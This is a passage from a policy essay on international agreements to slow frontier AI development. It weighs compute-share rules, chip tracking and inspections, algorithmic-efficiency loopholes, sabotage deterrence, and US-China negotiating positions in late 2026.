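The second option leaves 5% of a company's computing power for making models more capable. It avoids the dispute over what counts as safety research by requiring companies to publish the research they do as safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that used its safety computing power for capability research would fund that research and then have to share the results with its competitors.

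Fixed shares of computing power allow more research as companies buy chips. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan's model assumes, then after 26 months 5% of it will equal its entire present stock. Lifland and colleagues would therefore measure capabilities and adjust the shares, which again requires deciding how fast capabilities should rise.

The fourth option comes closest to limiting the danger itself. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. Lifland and colleagues admit that a limit of 1% a month is enormously high compared with the risks regulators accept in aviation. Three companies at that level would create a 42% risk over 18 months. They offer the figure as an example of what might be achievable while staying ahead of China, since they put the risk of going at full speed at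 75%. If one assessor estimated 0.5% and another 2%, the weight given to each would determine whether the company was within the limit.

They also disagree among themselves about when to begin. All of them favour aggressive pacing once AI can fully automate software engineering, which they expect between 2027 and 2030, going by their median forecasts. Some think starting now would clearly be good, while others think it would have little or no benefit.

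### What inspectors could count

A treaty would depend heavily on tracking chips, because they are expensive and only a few factories make the advanced ones. Inspectors at those factories could record where every new chip went. Existing chips are harder to trace, but large data centres are easy to spot because of their size and electricity use.

Scher and colleagues think a country could hardly hide a data centre equivalent to 100,000 H100s, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one equivalent to 10,000. To find smaller ones, governments would have to search their own territory using sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians. Under the draft agreement, they would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and move it into a declared facility.

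The small data centres matter a great deal under such a low limit. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 28 hours, and 1,000 could do it in 12 days. Foreign intelligence agencies might therefore miss a data centre that could break the treaty within two weeks. The other side would have to rely on the host government's search, watched by inspectors, and on the right to demand further inspections.

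The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In their summary of an interview about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. They write that monitoring equipment would initially cost under $10 billion and would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

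If a country had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, even 1.5% of its stock would be equivalent to 150,000 H100s. If the country could assemble these chips in one place undetected, they could perform 10^26 operations in eight days. A secret programme would also be more dangerous under a halt than under Plan A, because everyone else would make no progress while it caught up.

Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were being used for. MIRI's draft allows a chip to be used to answer customers' questions, but the same chip could be used to train a banned model. The draft gives inspectors continuous physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of the checking, but Scher and colleagues think good ones are two to five years away. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for Plan A will take one or two years.

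### What inspectors could not count

A better training method may be only a few pages of mathematics, and it uses no electricity until someone tries it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would exceed it. At the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues later estimated, a single H100 would exceed the limit within two years.

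Sudden advances are worse, because nobody would have time to lower the limits. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, produced a gain of about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might hardly need specialised chips.

MIRI's draft therefore bans research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty impossible to verify. Scher and colleagues regret this but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of secret research.

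This check would catch a laboratory that used a forbidden method in a declared facility, but not one that saved the method for later. Governments would also have to decide which research to forbid. The draft is meant to protect medical AI, but a technique that makes medical AI cheaper to train may do the same for general models.

Plan A would instead make AI research public. According to Lifland and colleagues, this would make verification easier and discourage capability research, since a company could not keep its discoveries to itself. But a secret programme could use everything the open laboratories published. The plan relies on keeping such a programme short of chips and on the monitored laboratories staying far enough ahead of it.

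### Frontier models from smaller training runs

Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations raised doubts about agreements that depend on verifying compute. The next day, a user of the forum LessWrong called it "really bad news" for such agreements. backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that better methods could be published safely under Plan A only because every data centre big enough to use them would be monitored. If a frontier model needs less compute, a smaller and possibly hidden data centre might be enough to train it.

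Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10^26. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 and that newer methods are three times as efficient, so a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it today. On this view, the important figure is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. A third user thought the main consequence was that Plan A's pause could not last as long, because secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed.

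The second reply seems right even if Nesov's guesses are accurate. At the speed in MIRI's calculations, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about four months. If efficiency then improved sixfold in a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 20 days. A secret programme would also need compute for experiments, but under Plan A other laboratories would do many of these and publish the results.

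MIRI's draft is less exposed to this problem because its limit, 10^24, is a hundred times lower than 10^26. But the disclosure also suggests that methods have improved quickly, and a low limit stays effective only as long as the ban on research holds.

### Sabotage as enforcement

States might restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. No state would try to dominate the others through AI, because each would expect the others to sabotage its project. They might begin with spying and hacking and, if that failed, bomb its data centres.

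The most obvious objection is that AI improves gradually, so no single event prompts a rival to act. Suppose that losing to a dominant rival would do a state 100 units of harm, that attacking the rival's data centres would do it 10, and that each month of waiting adds a 2% chance of losing. Waiting one more month adds only 2 units of expected harm, so a state that considers one month at a time never attacks. Yet over a year the chance of losing comes to about 22%, and the expected harm to 22 units. The other parties to the Iran deal faced a similar problem when each breach was too small to justify ending the agreement.

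Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states tell one another in advance how they would escalate, and make their data centres more transparent. An escalation ladder helps in the example. If a state loses 1 unit by hacking its rival but removes that month's risk, hacking is worth doing in the first month. A state could also respond mildly to an ambiguous threat and more severely as the evidence grew.

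An announced escalation ladder still needs a defined trigger for each step. The most natural trigger is recursive self-improvement, but by Anthropic's count Claude already leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. A rival could think the danger begins at 50% or at 90%, and the company's own government could disagree. Mild sabotage also gives the target time to repair the damage and move its chips somewhere safer.

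The proposed treaties also rely partly on force. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a limited number of known places, partly so that other countries could disable them if a government broke the agreement. Lifland and colleagues note that Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction". One reason is that a long slowdown would leave many chips that nobody was using to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, their owners could start using them all to improve AI, which might then advance faster than it would have without the slowdown.

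### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Neither government has accepted any limit. On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in", according to Common Dreams. He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. A law banning superintelligence would therefore have to make clear that the term did not mean all AI.

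China had also rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, and its state media have criticised American policy more broadly. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* reports that a *Global Times* commentary that summer said the United States had failed to hold China back by denying it resources.

The two governments have nevertheless begun to discuss AI at the highest level. It was on the agenda when Trump met President Xi Jinping in May, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), and again when Xi visited Washington in September. Before the September meeting, Tech Trenches relayed press reports of what each side wanted, and none of the requests concerned the speed of AI development. The Americans hoped to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks, sharing information about threats, and Chinese companies' use of American models' answers to train their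 own models. China wanted the United States to loosen its controls on chip exports.

Trump and Xi arranged to meet again in Shenzhen in November. Just before Trump left, his administration announced new controls on overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. China had asked for nearly the opposite.

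Chinese officials and experts may also take a different lesson from the Cold War than Americans do. When the columnist in Townhall reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build nuclear cooperation after the Cuban missile crisis, the counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### A limit that freezes second place

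A limit affects the leading country differently from the one behind it. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies. Chinese companies train models on the answers of American models and copy methods that others have paid to test. They can also buy training data a few months after American companies do, when it is cheaper.

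ChinaTalk also cites an estimate that the leading American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. The two countries could therefore agree to slow down and still disagree sharply about the rule:

| Rule | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Each country stops at its present level | China stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts |
| Neither country goes beyond the present American level | China catches up, perhaps in about a year |
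| Both spend the same share of computing power on capability research | American laboratories still have 16 times as much for research |

China would object to the first and third rules for the same reason that Japan objected to a fixed ratio of battleships. The second rule would suit China. According to Astral Codex Ten, China would probably accept Plan A, partly because a shared ceiling would turn a race it is losing into a tie. The United States would have to give up its lead to get this agreement, and Scher and colleagues admit that the same is true of their draft.

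In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not sign a deal that leaves it in second place permanently. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Chips are the most obvious thing to restrict. If China expected to fall further behind without an agreement, it would have more reason to accept one, and the United States could offer to ease the restrictions in return.

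The threat works as leverage only if the president can withdraw it. GZERO Media expects Congress to add more export controls to the annual defence bill, and controls written into law would be harder to trade away. The leverage may also be shrinking. When the United States offered to sell China better chips, Beijing told companies to pause their orders and buy Chinese chips, according to Tech Trenches. But GZERO Media sees the continued smuggling of American chips as a sign that China still depends on them.

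ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow AI development without a deal and probably keep its lead. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer to learn from them. Cutting American research computing would shrink the lead, but less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last.

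A rough calculation barely supports this for a large cut. ChinaTalk reports that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself give a lead of about 13 months. If American companies now use half their computing power for capability research and cut this to 5%, as under the 70% and 25% shares, while Chinese companies change nothing, the American advantage in research computing would fall from 16-fold to 1.6-fold. On the same logarithmic scale, that gives a lead of about two months. Anything Chinese companies continued to learn from American ones would shorten that lead further.

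The United States could also slow down alone for only a limited time before losing its lead. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began, and Lifland and colleagues think it would take about a year. An agreement between the two countries could last much longer, although Scher and colleagues expect a third country to reach the frontier within a couple of years unless the agreement covers the whole world. If the United States used up its lead before negotiating, China would no longer have to fear that a limit would keep it in second place, but the United States would have less to offer in exchange for a limit.
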